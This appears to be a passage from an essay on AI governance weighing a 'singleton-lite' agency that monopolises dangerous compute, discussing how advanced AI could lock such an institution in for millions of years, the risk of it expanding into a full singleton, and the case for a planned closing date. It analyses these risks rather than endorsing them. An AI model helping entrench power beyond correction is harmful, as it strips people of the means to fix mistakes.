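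Plan A is only a rough guide, because it would not create a single global regulator, as Rodriguez and Cox note in their summary of an interview about the plan. Each country would regulate its own companies, so a government could leave without seizing anything. Leaving a singleton-lite would be harder because the agency would hold the machines, but the agency would have much more power to abuse. A singleton-lite might therefore have a lower leakage rate than Plan A and a higher expansion rate.

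### If AI made the agency permanent

Past institutions may be a poor guide to how long one run by advanced AI could last. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve complex values exactly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Human institutions drift partly because their leaders die and their successors interpret the rules differently. Digital systems can be copied exactly, so an institution could store many copies of an AI that understood its original goals, compare them to detect errors, and consult them when new questions arose. If the institution also had enough power to defeat every challenger, very little on Earth could remove it. Bostrom likewise suggested in 2005 that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually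 stable.

This is a claim about what would be technically possible. It assumes that people can give an AI system the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar argument about societies lasting billions of years, relying partly on informal notes by Riedel. He later called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. The 2022 analysis is more thorough, but nobody can test a prediction about the next million years.

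Advanced AI would more easily stabilise a full singleton than a singleton-lite. A full singleton has already expanded as far as it can, so it can end only by losing power, whereas a singleton-lite can also end by expanding into a full singleton. To last a million years on average, a singleton-lite would need a combined rate of leakage and expansion of 0.0001% a year. If AI ended leakage entirely but left expansion at 1% a year, the singleton-lite would last only 100 years on average and would always end by becoming a full singleton.

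AI systems might also be able to keep the agency from expanding. Their builders could give them the agency's limits as a goal, so that they refused any order to go beyond the controlled sector. That would remove much of the danger from an ambitious director. But if the founders had drawn the line around the wrong technologies, or shared the benefits unfairly, people might have no way to correct the mistake.

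Some tools, such as reliable lie detectors, would affect both rates. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, describes how they would make international agreements more stable, because anyone planning to cheat would need an excuse for refusing a test. The agency's leaders could also use them to find disloyal staff. The detectors would reduce expansion only if outsiders could test the leaders too.

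### A monopoly meant to end

The monopoly's short life is a defect if the technology will always be too dangerous for people to have. If anyone with a powerful computer could destroy the world in 2100 as easily as in 2040, a monopoly that lasted 33 years would only postpone the disaster. But if the danger comes mainly from a lack of preparation, postponement could be the whole purpose, because people could use the time to learn how to make AI safe and to build defences against its misuse. Christiano's reasoning in his original essay was similar. He accepted that AI control was "delaying the inevitable" and defended it anyway.

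How long the delay should last depends on what is lost by waiting. Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year for the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, each year of waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years. If only people alive today mattered, the case for a long delay would be weaker, because some of them would die while waiting for medical advances that superintelligence might bring.

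A singleton-lite might also expand into a full singleton. Suppose the chance of this is 1% a year, and half of the resulting full singletons would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. Expansion then makes each year of waiting as bad as adding 0.5 percentage points to the risk from AI, and the other drawbacks of waiting bring the total to 0.6. Suppose also that the risk from AI starts at 30%, and that each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year's research removes 3 points, but after 16 years the gain from another year falls below 0.6, and it would be better to stop. Without the risk of expansion, waiting would be worthwhile for 33 years. All these inputs are guesses, but whenever research brings smaller gains over time, the agency should close sooner if it is more likely to abuse its power.

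A planned end would also make a full singleton less likely. At the model's starting rates, an agency that kept to a 15-year closing date would have a 64% chance of reaching it, a 24% chance of losing its monopoly first and a 12% chance of becoming a full singleton. Without a closing date, the chance of becoming a full singleton would be 33%.

Closing a singleton-lite could itself be dangerous. According to *Additional Research for Plan A*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, has warned that a deal which lets governments build up a large stock of chips creates "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, they could quickly use those chips to race for superintelligence. To address this risk, Plan A would put America's new datacenters in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where their owners could not defend them and would destroy them on leaving. Friedman objects that exposed datacenters could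 tempt governments to strike first or to seize them during a false alarm. A singleton-lite would put even more chips in fewer hands, so its founders would need to agree in advance on who would get them or how to destroy them if it closed.

The agency could give up its monopoly in stages rather than all at once, releasing a type of computer or factory once people had adequate defences against its misuse and keeping the rest. Carlsmith prefers a similar approach to AI, in which restraint applies afresh at each new level and developers can go further once they meet its standards. The US Atomic Energy Commission gave up its monopoly in stages, first over reactors and then over their fuel. But Congress made those decisions, and a singleton-lite that made them itself might never conclude that the world was ready.
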